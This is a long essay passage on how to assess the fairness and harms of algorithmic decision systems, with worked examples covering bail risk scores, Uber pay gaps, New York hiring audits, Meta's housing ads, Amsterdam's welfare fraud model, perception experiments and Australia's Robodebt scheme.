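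Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) that adding a fact about each person to a model can improve its predictions of a proxy while worsening its predictions of the real outcome. In the simplest case, this happens when, among people whose other data in the model are the same, the fact is associated with the proxy and the real outcome in opposite directions. For example, patients who live far from a hospital might be slightly sicker than their records suggest but spend less on care because the journey is hard. Adding where they live to the model would make its predictions of their spending more accurate, but would also make it underestimate their need by more.

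### Kentucky's judges

Judges in Kentucky changed the results of a risk score a great deal, unlike the hospital's doctors, who changed the software's results very little. A 2011 law required the judges to consider the score when setting bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Megan Stevenson, 2018) studied the law's effects in more than a million criminal cases.

White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. In Narayanan's account of Stevenson's findings, judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races. Stevenson did not attribute the disparity to a score that was more biased than the judges.

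A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its release rate rises by 10 percentage points for both groups. An urban county has 500 of each, and its rate rises by 2 points for both groups. Across the two counties, the release rate rises by 7.1 points for white defendants and 3.3 points for Black defendants, though no judge has responded differently to the two races.

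Whether this is unfair depends on whose conduct is in question. A company that sold the score could fairly say that it hadn't caused the gap. The state has a weaker excuse, because it introduced the score knowing that courts would use it differently. Similar increases within a county also don't show how large the gap there was before. If judges in one county used to release 70% of white and 60% of Black defendants, and both rates rose by five points, Black defendants would still be ten points behind.

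Stevenson found that releases rose slightly overall and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits, so an evaluation in the first few months would have exaggerated the effect.

Court records show when a judge overrode a score but seldom why. Overrides are not always due to error or prejudice. Narayanan cites research in which judges often overrode scores because they thought younger defendants were less culpable, and another study in which about 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. A merciful override can look the same as a prejudiced one in a table of outcomes.

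### Uber drivers' pay

Researchers who find a gap usually try to explain it, and the explanation can be more contentious than the gap. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2018) analysed the records of more than a million American Uber drivers and found that women earned about 7% less per hour than men. It attributed the whole gap to where people drove, their experience on the platform and how fast they drove, with speed accounting for about half.

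The study by Cook and colleagues is strong evidence against the charge that Uber paid women less than men for the same trips. Uber's fares depended on time, distance and local demand, and the formula did not use the driver's gender. Riders might still have cancelled when they saw a woman's name, but Cook and colleagues found no sign that this lowered women's pay. The study also shows that a job with flexible hours and a uniform pay formula can still produce a gender pay gap, which some economists had doubted. A faster driver completes more trips in an hour, and an experienced one learns where and when to find good fares.

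Narayanan objects that each of the three factors may reflect discrimination. Women may avoid certain areas because they aren't safe there. They may have less experience because harassment drives some of them away. And women who drive fast may seem aggressive to passengers and get lower ratings than men who do the same. Controlling for these factors would then remove part of the discrimination the researchers were looking for.

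Cook and colleagues partly concede the first point, since they name safety as one reason drivers choose where to work, though a smaller one than where they live. Narayanan offers no data for the other two points, which are hypotheses about ratings and harassment. Uber could test the ratings hypothesis by comparing men and women who drive at the same speed on similar routes. The harassment hypothesis is harder to test because the researchers had no data on complaints or on why drivers left.

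His most serious criticism concerns drivers who quit. He says that women were 2.7 times as likely as men to leave the platform, and that the study mentions this only in passing. The study's own summary figures show a smaller difference, with about 65% of men and 77% of women stopping within six months. Even that difference matters, because drivers who leave early don't become experienced. Suppose new drivers earn $20 an hour and experienced ones $22.80, and that half of the men but only a quarter of the women are experienced. Men then average $21.40 and women $20.70, a gap of about 3%. Controlling for experience reduces the gap to zero, whether the women who quit left for better jobs or because passengers harassed them.

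A higher exit rate doesn't by itself show discrimination. Cook and colleagues suggest that women's time outside paid work is more valuable on average, for instance because they do more childcare, and this could also lead them to quit sooner. Trip records can't settle the question because they end when a driver quits, but interviews with former drivers would help.

Several of the study's authors worked for Uber, which raises the question of which data a company makes available, though it doesn't make their calculations wrong. Narayanan points out that when technology companies were criticized for employing few women and Black people as engineers, they released figures for their whole workforce. Such figures can be accurate without showing who holds the best-paid jobs, which were the subject of the criticism.

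### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tried to make employers publish the comparison themselves. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

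If a tool passes 75 of 300 men (25%) and 40 of 200 women (20%), the ratio for women is 0.80. For tools that give a score, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. They calculate ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, so an audit can reveal a problem specific to Black women. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool.

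The ratio also depends on whether it compares pass rates or rejection rates. Suppose a tool passes 99% of men and 98% of women. The impact ratio is 0.99, which is close to parity, but the tool rejects women twice as often as men. If it instead passes 2% of men and 1% of women, the gap is still one percentage point and the rejection rates are almost identical, but the impact ratio is 0.50.

Few employers have published audits of their automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that the employer used such a tool. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell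 an employer with no such tool from one whose tool has an unfavorable ratio. The 18 published audits are also a poor guide to hiring software in general, because employers with good results had more reason to publish.

Even full compliance wouldn't show whether the tools work, since a program that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 for every large group. An auditor would also need data on how well people performed after they were hired, which the law doesn't require. Employers also never learn how the people they rejected would have performed. To address this, they could ignore the scores for a few months, hire by other means, and then check whether high scorers performed better.

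Comparing groups still reveals some bad tools. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and Narayanan counts this among the few cases where attention to discrimination led to an adequate remedy.

### Housing advertisements on Meta

Narayanan puts Meta's advertising system on the same short list, though he also cites a less favourable outside evaluation. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Meta's software decides which members of it see the advertisement. The US Justice Department alleged that this software steered housing advertisements by race and sex, and the two sides settled in 2022.

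Meta then built the Variance Reduction System. While a housing advertisement is running, the system compares the mix of sexes and estimated races among people who have seen it with the mix among everyone the advertiser was trying to reach, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. If half of the intended audience are women but only 30% of views so far have come from women, it tries to show the advertisement to more women. Meta doesn't record users' race, so it estimates racial shares from information such as surnames and postcodes. The settlement required the difference to be no more than 10% for about 92% of the relevant advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race.

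Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External evaluation of discrimination mitigation efforts in Meta's ad delivery*, tested the system by buying real advertisements and criticised these settlement terms for counting views rather than people. If an advertisement gets 1,000 views from 1,000 men and another 1,000 from 200 women who each see it five times, the views are equal, but five times as many men have seen it. The terms also let Meta apply the system only to small advertisers, and they let it close a gap by showing an advertisement to fewer people, which is a form of levelling down.

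In the experiments, the system made audiences more balanced. It also raised the cost of reaching each person, so advertisers reached fewer people unless they increased their budgets.

Lower reach is not always levelling down, as an invented example shows:

| People reached with the same budget | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| After, version 1 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
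| After, version 2 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

In version 1, 500 more women learn about the housing, and someone could reasonably think that is worth the loss to men. In version 2, men lose and no woman gains. Both versions score perfectly on a measure of balance, so regulators should require Meta to report how many people in each group an advertisement reaches for a given budget.

Imana and colleagues also tried their own approach, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. This is the most important result because it means that fairness did not require the extra cost. As outsiders, they could observe their own advertisements but not all the housing advertisements on the platform, and no delivery statistics show who went on to rent a home.

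The 10% figure was negotiated. Narayanan thinks such limits have to come from politics, because scholarship can't supply them. His example is Amazon, which in 2016 chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to have an address that qualified. A formula can be used to calculate that ratio, but not to decide how much of the country's history of segregation a retailer has to make up for.

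### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam checked its welfare software more thoroughly than most public bodies do. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contrasts the city with Rotterdam, which had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and with France's benefits agency, which had never audited its model for bias. After the national scandal over childcare benefits, Amsterdam's officials wanted to show that a city could do better.

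The Smart Check model flagged welfare applications that seemed worth investigating. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, but not their nationality, gender or age. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants and visit them at home, though a flag didn't mean rejection.

Lighthouse Reports calculated several metrics for the first version:

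| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the second. The city chose to equalise the third for a humane reason, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But equalising this measure can still leave innocent people in one group more likely to be flagged. The figures imply that only 40% of the non-Dutch group had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of the Dutch group. If the city had reduced wrong flags to 13.7% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for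 a Dutch one.

Those figures also depend on the investigators' verdicts being correct. The city admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation, so some of the difference between the groups may have come from the people who made the decisions.

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had staff review the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western nationalities. The team then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants among past cases that had deserved investigation, and doing the reverse among cases that had not. This nearly eliminated the gap between the two groups. The city did not try to correct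 other gaps, and the one between parents and people without children grew.

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The results below come from Lighthouse's analysis and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

| Who got more wrong flags? | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch | Women |
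| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The city itself found that bias had returned in the pilot. Its public entry for Smart Check, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, reports that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. That was a fair summary of the earlier tests, but the pilot results contradicted it. The entry, which the city last edited in September 2025, now lists the system as out of use but still omits those results.

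It isn't clear why the biases reversed. Lighthouse thinks the threshold for a flag was too low. Staff had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a model trained on those cases would greatly overestimate wrongdoing. That would explain why it flagged too many people, but not why the bias switched from one group to another.

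Chance may be part of the explanation. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 16% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 30% and 36.6%, chance would do so less than 1% of the time. The relative difference is 22% in both cases, so readers need the counts behind the published percentage to judge how easily chance could have produced the gap. The apparent success of the reweighting calls for the same caution, because a gap of about zero in one set of applications did not guarantee a small gap in the next.

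The pilot also missed its goal of flagging fewer people while finding more problems. The model flagged more people, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* judges it no more effective than the caseworkers. Accounts differ on how direct that comparison was. The Pulitzer Center's story says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse's analysis says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first check. If Lighthouse is right, nobody knows how biased caseworkers would have been in the same months.

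Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse's code itself and returned totals for eight characteristics, one at a time. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women worse off. The totals can't show whether it did, because they cover migrants and women separately.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, finds the decision awkward because it returned applicants to a process that the city's analysis had also found to be biased. He has a point, at least about consistency, because the city cancelled the model for favouring the same groups that its caseworkers favoured but has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. But a new system that costs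 over €500,000 is hard to justify if it performs no better than the old process.

### The welfare recipients' objection

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had opposed Smart Check long before the pilot produced results. City staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021 and dropped some variables, including age, in response to its comments. But after three meetings the council no longer wanted to take part in the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights "and should be discontinued". It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

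This objection is mainly about what the city owes each applicant, and perfectly equal error rates wouldn't have answered it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, says it also opposed the pilot because of the risk of a discriminatory computer system, and that the existing process was discriminatory too. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls", leaving people less able to get mistakes corrected.

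Officials could have answered the council's argument about proportionality with evidence, though Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that anything would have won the council over. He thinks that there was too much emotion about the benefits system and that members feared another scandal. But the argument about proportionality doesn't depend on emotion. Officials had predicted that Smart Check would lead to fewer investigations and spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection. If that had happened, the council would have been opposing a system that intruded on fewer people than the caseworkers did. The city could also have pointed to its safeguards, which required one member of staff to check every flag and another to make the final decision.

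The city was less candid in its later account of the consultation than in reporting its bias tests. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, from openresearch.amsterdam, presents Smart Check as an example of working with citizens and credits the council with "valuable input" on its design and use. It mentions that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm but omits the council's request that it do so.

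An older Amsterdam policy shows why comparing selection rates is not enough to assess the council's complaint. Until 2007, the welfare department visited every applicant's home. Every group was equally likely to get a visit, so the comparison would have found no gap. To judge whether such a policy is proportionate, one would have to count the visits that found nothing wrong and ask what the visits were like for applicants.

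## Experiments and surveys: how people experience algorithmic decisions

Researchers can ask people how they experience automated decisions. In a typical experiment, all participants read about the same invented decision, but half read that a manager made it and half that an algorithm did. Researchers assign the versions at random, so a reliable difference between the two groups' ratings shows that it matters who or what made the decision. In large surveys, researchers ask workers about their actual jobs. The answers can show how common an experience is, but usually not what causes it.

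In most of the experiments, people rate algorithms as less fair or less respectful than human decision-makers. The gap is often small, and ratings also depend heavily on whether the decision favors the person giving them.

### The remark about a percentage

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 19 people in a small British city about 15 invented cases of decisions made by a computer, such as refusing someone a loan or a promotion. One participant objected that a decision was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignored the man's actual ability. Others were less troubled. One thought the computer had reasoned much as they would have, and another found it hard to judge a computer morally when it only does what people tell it to do.

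The interviews show what kinds of objections people raise, but not that automation provoked them, because a computer made every decision and every outcome was bad. The complaint about percentages would apply equally to a bank clerk using a table of default rates. The study is famous for a remark about dignity, but it has no numerical measure of dignity because people in early tests found the usual questions about respectful treatment hard to apply to a computer, and the team left them out.

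Binns and colleagues measured the effect of different explanations. In an online experiment with 325 people, most participants saw one style of explanation throughout, and the style made little difference to how fair they found the decisions. Another 65 people compared four styles for the same decision. They disliked explanations based on a similar past customer and preferred explanations of what would have changed the result, such as a higher income. A rejected applicant normally gets only one explanation, so the larger experiment is probably the better guide to real life.

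### Fewer biases, lower ratings

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) argues that an algorithm could be less biased than managers and still seem less fair, because employees expect it to ignore qualities that are hard to count. In the first of five experiments, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce. They rated the fairness of the process on a scale from 1 to 7, with an average of 4.9 if managers chose the workers and 4.2 if an algorithm did. They thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, but paid less attention to qualities like leadership and attitude.

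Psychologists often report such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. Here *d* was 0.50. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about managers would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read about the algorithm about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

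Newman and colleagues then described a new personnel process to 1,654 employees of a large private university, who knew that their employer was planning changes. This time, the ratings of human teams and algorithms differed by only *d* = 0.11, which corresponds to 53%. Emphasising hours worked and profitability, instead of leadership and potential, had a slightly larger effect, lowering the ratings of both human teams and algorithms (*d* = 0.18).

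Adding a person didn't always help. When staff could adjust an algorithm's bonus decisions by up to 10%, people still rated the process much like a fully automated one. They were happier with a human team that could consult an algorithm. Explaining the process could even widen the gap in ratings between human and algorithmic decisions. In the last experiment, 213 students prepared for a video interview that they believed would affect their job prospects. Students who weren't told what the evaluator would look for rated human and algorithmic evaluation about equally. Telling them made the process seem fairer only if the evaluator was human.

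The title slightly overstates what the experiments show. Participants never had to choose between a manager they knew was biased and an algorithm they knew was less biased, and many might have chosen the algorithm. Newman and colleagues also suspect that most participants worried more about inaccuracy than disrespect. If so, employers could address much of the complaint by using software that takes account of leadership and attitude, and convincing employees that it does.

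### Good news from a machine

In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) asked 446 North American workers to imagine a manager or an AI making decisions about hiring, training, work allocation, bonuses, promotion and dismissal. Both used the same information. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far the decision-maker had treated them with dignity and respect, and how far it had treated them like an object.

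| Decision | Dignity and respect | Treated like an object |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, favourable | 3.88 | 2.53 |
| AI, favourable | 3.29 | 3.42 |
| Manager, unfavourable | 3.06 | 3.05 |
| AI, unfavourable | 2.92 | 3.62 |

Good news from an AI seemed more respectful than bad news from a manager, but also more dehumanising. An applicant can apparently feel both respected and dehumanised by software. Researchers who asked only about respect could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those who asked only about dehumanisation.

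When the news was bad, the difference in respect scores between the manager and the AI was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from no gap to about a third of a point. The AI still scored more than half a point worse on treating people like objects.

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, ran a similar experiment on medical decisions with 478 people. They counted a diagnosis as the favourable outcome, even a diagnosis of skin cancer, because it explained the patient's symptoms. The ratings for respect were:

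| Decision | Human | AI | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis made | 3.69 | 3.39 | Yes |
| No diagnosis | 3.55 | 3.14 | Yes |
| Kidney or ventilator given | 3.55 | 3.37 | No |
| Kidney or ventilator withheld | 3.06 | 2.80 | No |

Formosa and colleagues conclude that the decision-maker matters more in diagnosis and the outcome matters more when hospitals ration scarce resources. The claim about outcomes is well supported, because getting the kidney or ventilator raised the ratings by about half a point no matter who decided.

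The contrast between decision-makers is weaker. The gap between human and AI averages 0.36 points for diagnosis and 0.22 for rationing, and the published standard errors imply that chance could easily explain the difference between these averages. The average gap for rationing would also be significant if tested alone (p ≈ 0.03). The study had less statistical power to find a gap for rationing because it collected 484 answers about rationing and 707 about diagnosis. Participants also rated the AI as more dehumanising in all four situations.

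### Where algorithms do better

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that how fair people consider an algorithm depends on the field, the task and the stakes. In a 2018 American experiment by Min Kyung Lee, participants judged algorithms less fair than people at tasks such as hiring and evaluating workers, but were more comfortable with them for mechanical tasks. Nearly all the evidence on public perceptions of algorithmic fairness comes from Western democracies, so it is weak evidence of how people elsewhere would react.

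People sometimes prefer algorithms to humans. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes "algorithm appreciation", in which people follow identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. People who show this preference may still dislike automated rejection, since they can ignore advice but not a rejection. Bankins and colleagues also point out that algorithm appreciation often appears in relatively objective decisions that may not affect the person directly.

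People sometimes consider an AI system fairer when its accuracy differs between groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer-detection systems used on two racial groups. Participants preferred a combined system that was equally accurate for both groups when they had no information about how well separate models worked for each group, or when they learned that the separate models worked equally well. When the separate models worked better for one group, participants tended to consider it fairer for the combined system to preserve that difference.

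The study was small and recruited its participants largely through technical mailing lists and groups in 2023 and 2024. The paper's abstract suggests that participants were more willing to accept unequal accuracy when one group had less training data, but according to its introduction they were less willing. Even a clear majority in favour of preserving the difference wouldn't settle whether the system was fair to the patients whose cancers it missed more often.

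### What job seekers want besides accuracy

Many earlier experiments left participants to guess how accurate the algorithm was, so a preference for a human might only have been a preference for fewer mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, separated these two preferences. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. Each system's features varied at random, including the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that a job seeker would choose a system.

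| Change to the system | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, with AI help | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| The system has an independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The appeal is the most informative of these. Out of 100 qualified applicants, appeals could correct up to 30 rejections if the system wrongly rejects 30%, but no more than 10 if it wrongly rejects 10%. If people valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, they should value them much more in the worse system. Wang and colleagues found that the value people placed on appeals hardly changed, and an equivalence test showed that any change was smaller than three percentage points.

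That is fairly good evidence that job seekers want more from an appeal than a lower error rate. It doesn't show that they want dignity, because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, concern for one's standing, concern for dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the same pattern. People may also expect appeals to fail in a system that makes many mistakes, which would offset the greater need for them, or they may not have worked out how the error rate affects the value of an appeal.

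Giving applicants rights could, in theory, make up for the absence of a human decision-maker. The average effects, added together, suggest that an AI that decides alone but offers both an appeal and the option of a human from the start would be about as attractive as a human-led system that offers neither. An appeal alone would make up a little over half the difference. However, the experiment attached no drawbacks to these rights, while real appeals take time and may achieve nothing.

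Job seekers valued the bias audit least, perhaps because an audit gives rejected applicants nothing they can use. This finding fits the claim that people care about more than comparisons between groups, but it is a poor reason to stop auditing. Applicants can rarely detect discrimination on their own, and the average across all job seekers could hide much stronger support for audits among those who expect to face discrimination.

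The respondents also had to pick one system from each pair, even if they disliked both. In separate questions, they rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. An employer that still receives plenty of applications can't conclude that applicants approve of its software.

### Software as a manager

Worker surveys cover software that already affects people's jobs, rather than the imagined situations used in experiments. Much of this software is used for algorithmic management, which means instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers with software. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) surveyed working-age people in all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025. Its policy brief, *Data from the AIM-WORK survey* (2025), describes a "platformisation of work", in which ordinary employers adopt the digital methods of companies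 that run delivery or taxi apps.

According to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*, 37% of EU workers said their employer tracked their working hours, and 36% said it monitored when they entered and left. About a quarter worked under some form of algorithmic management. Workers under physical monitoring or the full range of digital control often reported more stress and less autonomy. The effects seemed milder for workers whose employers monitored only their digital activity, particularly remote workers.

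In the United States, a survey by the think tank Equitable Growth (2024) found that most workers reported some electronic monitoring and that non-White workers reported more of it. Monitoring is therefore partly a matter of disparity, although the objection to being watched all day applies even when everyone is monitored equally. The survey also linked monitoring for disciplinary reasons to worse health.

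The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers instead of workers. In the United States, 90% said their firms used at least one tool of this kind, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures are high partly because the definition includes simple software for recording working time. Sixty per cent of managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those who used them had concerns, most often that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision (28%).

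None of these surveys can easily separate the effects of software from the effects of the job. A warehouse with tight deadlines may buy tracking software, but its staff might be just as stressed without it. The software may even help in some ways. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, an article by the JRC survey's researchers, cites case studies in which such systems often reduced physical risks to workers but increased psychological ones.

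An experiment can vary the software while keeping the job the same. Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes a laboratory experiment in which workers from three German manufacturing firms used a simulated system that the researchers altered. Consulting workers led to a design that kept the productivity gains and improved job quality. Such software therefore does not inevitably harm workers, though this result comes from a simulation, and managers in a real factory may ignore workers' advice.

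### Autonomy and stress as proxies for power

Low autonomy, monitoring and stress are imperfect proxies for employers' domination of their workers. A train driver has little choice about when to leave the station or how fast to go, but may have a strong union and a good procedure for challenging a manager's decisions. A courier who chooses her own hours has more everyday autonomy, yet the platform may be able to close her account without giving a reason. A survey that measured only control over daily tasks would wrongly rank the driver as the more dominated of the two.

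Stress is an even weaker proxy for power, since surgeons and chief executives also have stressful jobs. Monitoring is somewhat closer, because a manager who sees everything has more opportunities to interfere, but much depends on what he may do with the information. The OECD's question about accountability comes closest, but the OECD asked managers, who are seldom the ones trying to get a decision reversed.

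It would be more useful to ask workers whether they know who can change the software's rules, and whether they know anyone who has successfully challenged a decision. Even if they don't know, that would be informative.

### Feeling respected and being respected

Ratings of respect measure how people feel they were treated, which can differ from how they were treated. In an experiment by Bankins and colleagues, the manager used the same information and behaved the same way in both versions of a scenario, but participants rated the manager 3.88 for dignity and respect after a favourable decision and 3.06 after an unfavourable one. One participant called a rejection unfair "because I deserved the job". The lower score reflects disappointment, unless turning someone down for training is itself disrespectful.

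The error can also run the other way, because an applicant who gets a friendly email may never learn that arbitrary software rejected her.

Another difficulty is that participants in these experiments react to imagined decisions. The researchers tell them who or what made the decision, which real applicants often don't know, and they lose nothing when an imaginary employer rejects them. Both differences could distort their reactions, but it is hard to say in which direction. Newman and colleagues found a smaller gap in perceived fairness among university employees than among online volunteers, but the gap was large again among students who expected a real interview and knew what the evaluator would look for.

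### Equal satisfaction and unequal treatment

People can also get used to poor treatment. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have long been deprived may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting, and so appear content. This can hide a disparity. In an invented example, a welfare agency answers complaints from group A in 10 days and from group B in 30. Group B expects to wait about 30 days because it always has. Everyone rates the agency 3 out of 5 if the wait matches what they expected, and adds or subtracts a point for every ten days faster or slower. Group B therefore gives the agency about a 3, even though it waits three times as long as group A.

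| | Actual wait | Expected wait | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 days | 10 days | 3 |
| Group B | 30 days | 30 days | 3 |
| Group B, if the agency speeds up | 20 days | 30 days | 4 |
| Group B, if it learns how long group A waits | 30 days | 10 days | 1 |

An auditor who compared average satisfaction would find no gap, although group B waits three times as long as group A. If the agency cut group B's wait to 20 days, group B would report higher satisfaction than group A while still waiting twice as long. If a charity told group B's claimants how quickly the agency answers everyone else, their satisfaction would fall sharply with no change in the service. An agency that managed itself by satisfaction scores would therefore have a reason to keep claimants from learning about the difference.

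Researchers can partly correct for this by asking both groups to rate how the agency treated the same imaginary claimant, a technique called anchoring vignettes. If she waited 20 days, group A would give the agency a 2 and group B a 4, which would show that the groups have different standards. Comparing the groups' actual waits would be simpler.

Comparing groups wouldn't help if everyone's expectations fell together. Newman and colleagues end by asking whether people will become "inured to dehumanization" as algorithms spread. We can't tell from these experiments, because each records people's reactions over minutes, not years. If a survey in 2036 found that job applicants no longer minded automated rejection, the reason could be that they had learned the software was accurate and its appeals worked, or that they had stopped expecting anyone to read their applications. To tell which, researchers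 would have to look at what happened to applicants who appealed.

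## Testimony, public inquiries and court rulings: harm established without a disparity

Unlike survey researchers, public inquiries and courts can make an agency hand over its emails and can question the officials who wrote them. They have used these powers to establish that some automated systems did serious harm, often without comparing one group with another.

The fullest example is Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its overview, which is reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

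### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers could report earnings to the tax office as one annual total. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. If the average was higher than the income a person had declared, the system could treat the difference as undeclared income.

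Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, or $2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly declares that she now earns nothing. If her employer's report covers the whole year, the system counts her as earning $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work.

Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments* gives the rates for mid-2016, when a single person without children could receive $527.60 a fortnight. The first $104 of earnings made no difference. The benefit then fell by 50 cents for each dollar up to $254 and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. On an assumed income of $1,000, the reduction is:

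0.5 × (254 − 104) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 254) = $522.60

The system therefore calculates her entitlement as only $5 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights it puts the debt at $6,793.80, which the scheme's usual 10% penalty raises to $7,473.18. (Supplements such as rent assistance would change the figures slightly.) In fact she owes nothing. If her employer had reported the exact dates she worked, the system would have assigned all her earnings to the first half of the year and found no debt.

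Checking the figures online could make things worse. The first letter asked people to confirm their employer and the amount they had earned. A woman could truthfully confirm that she had earned $26,000 that year, but nobody warned her that the system would average the amount and use it to calculate a debt.

An auditor comparing false debts by race or sex might have found no gap, because the formula took no account of either. A comparison by type of work would have shown one, since averaging is accurate for people with steady wages but inaccurate for students and casual workers. The wrong was demanding money that people didn't owe, and it would have remained even if the government had closed this gap by sending false debts to people with steady jobs as well.

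### The burden of proof

Before Robodebt, officials already matched tax records with benefit records and used mismatches to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the government planned 866,857 reviews for three past financial years, and by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to disprove the discrepancy themselves or have a debt recorded against them.

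A witness quoted in Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* said this made clients "prove their innocence". That was often difficult. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the letters asked about earnings up to five years earlier. Some employers had closed, and some people didn't want a former boss to know they had claimed benefits. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

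Many people never responded. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% made contact, and the department was writing to some former recipients at addresses several years old. When people did not respond, the system used the average. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

Putting the burden of proof on the accused can be fair, and American employment law sometimes puts it on employers. But Robodebt made recipients answer an accusation based only on a calculation that couldn't show what they had earned in any particular fortnight. The department could also get the missing evidence much more easily than recipients could, because it had legal powers to demand it from employers.

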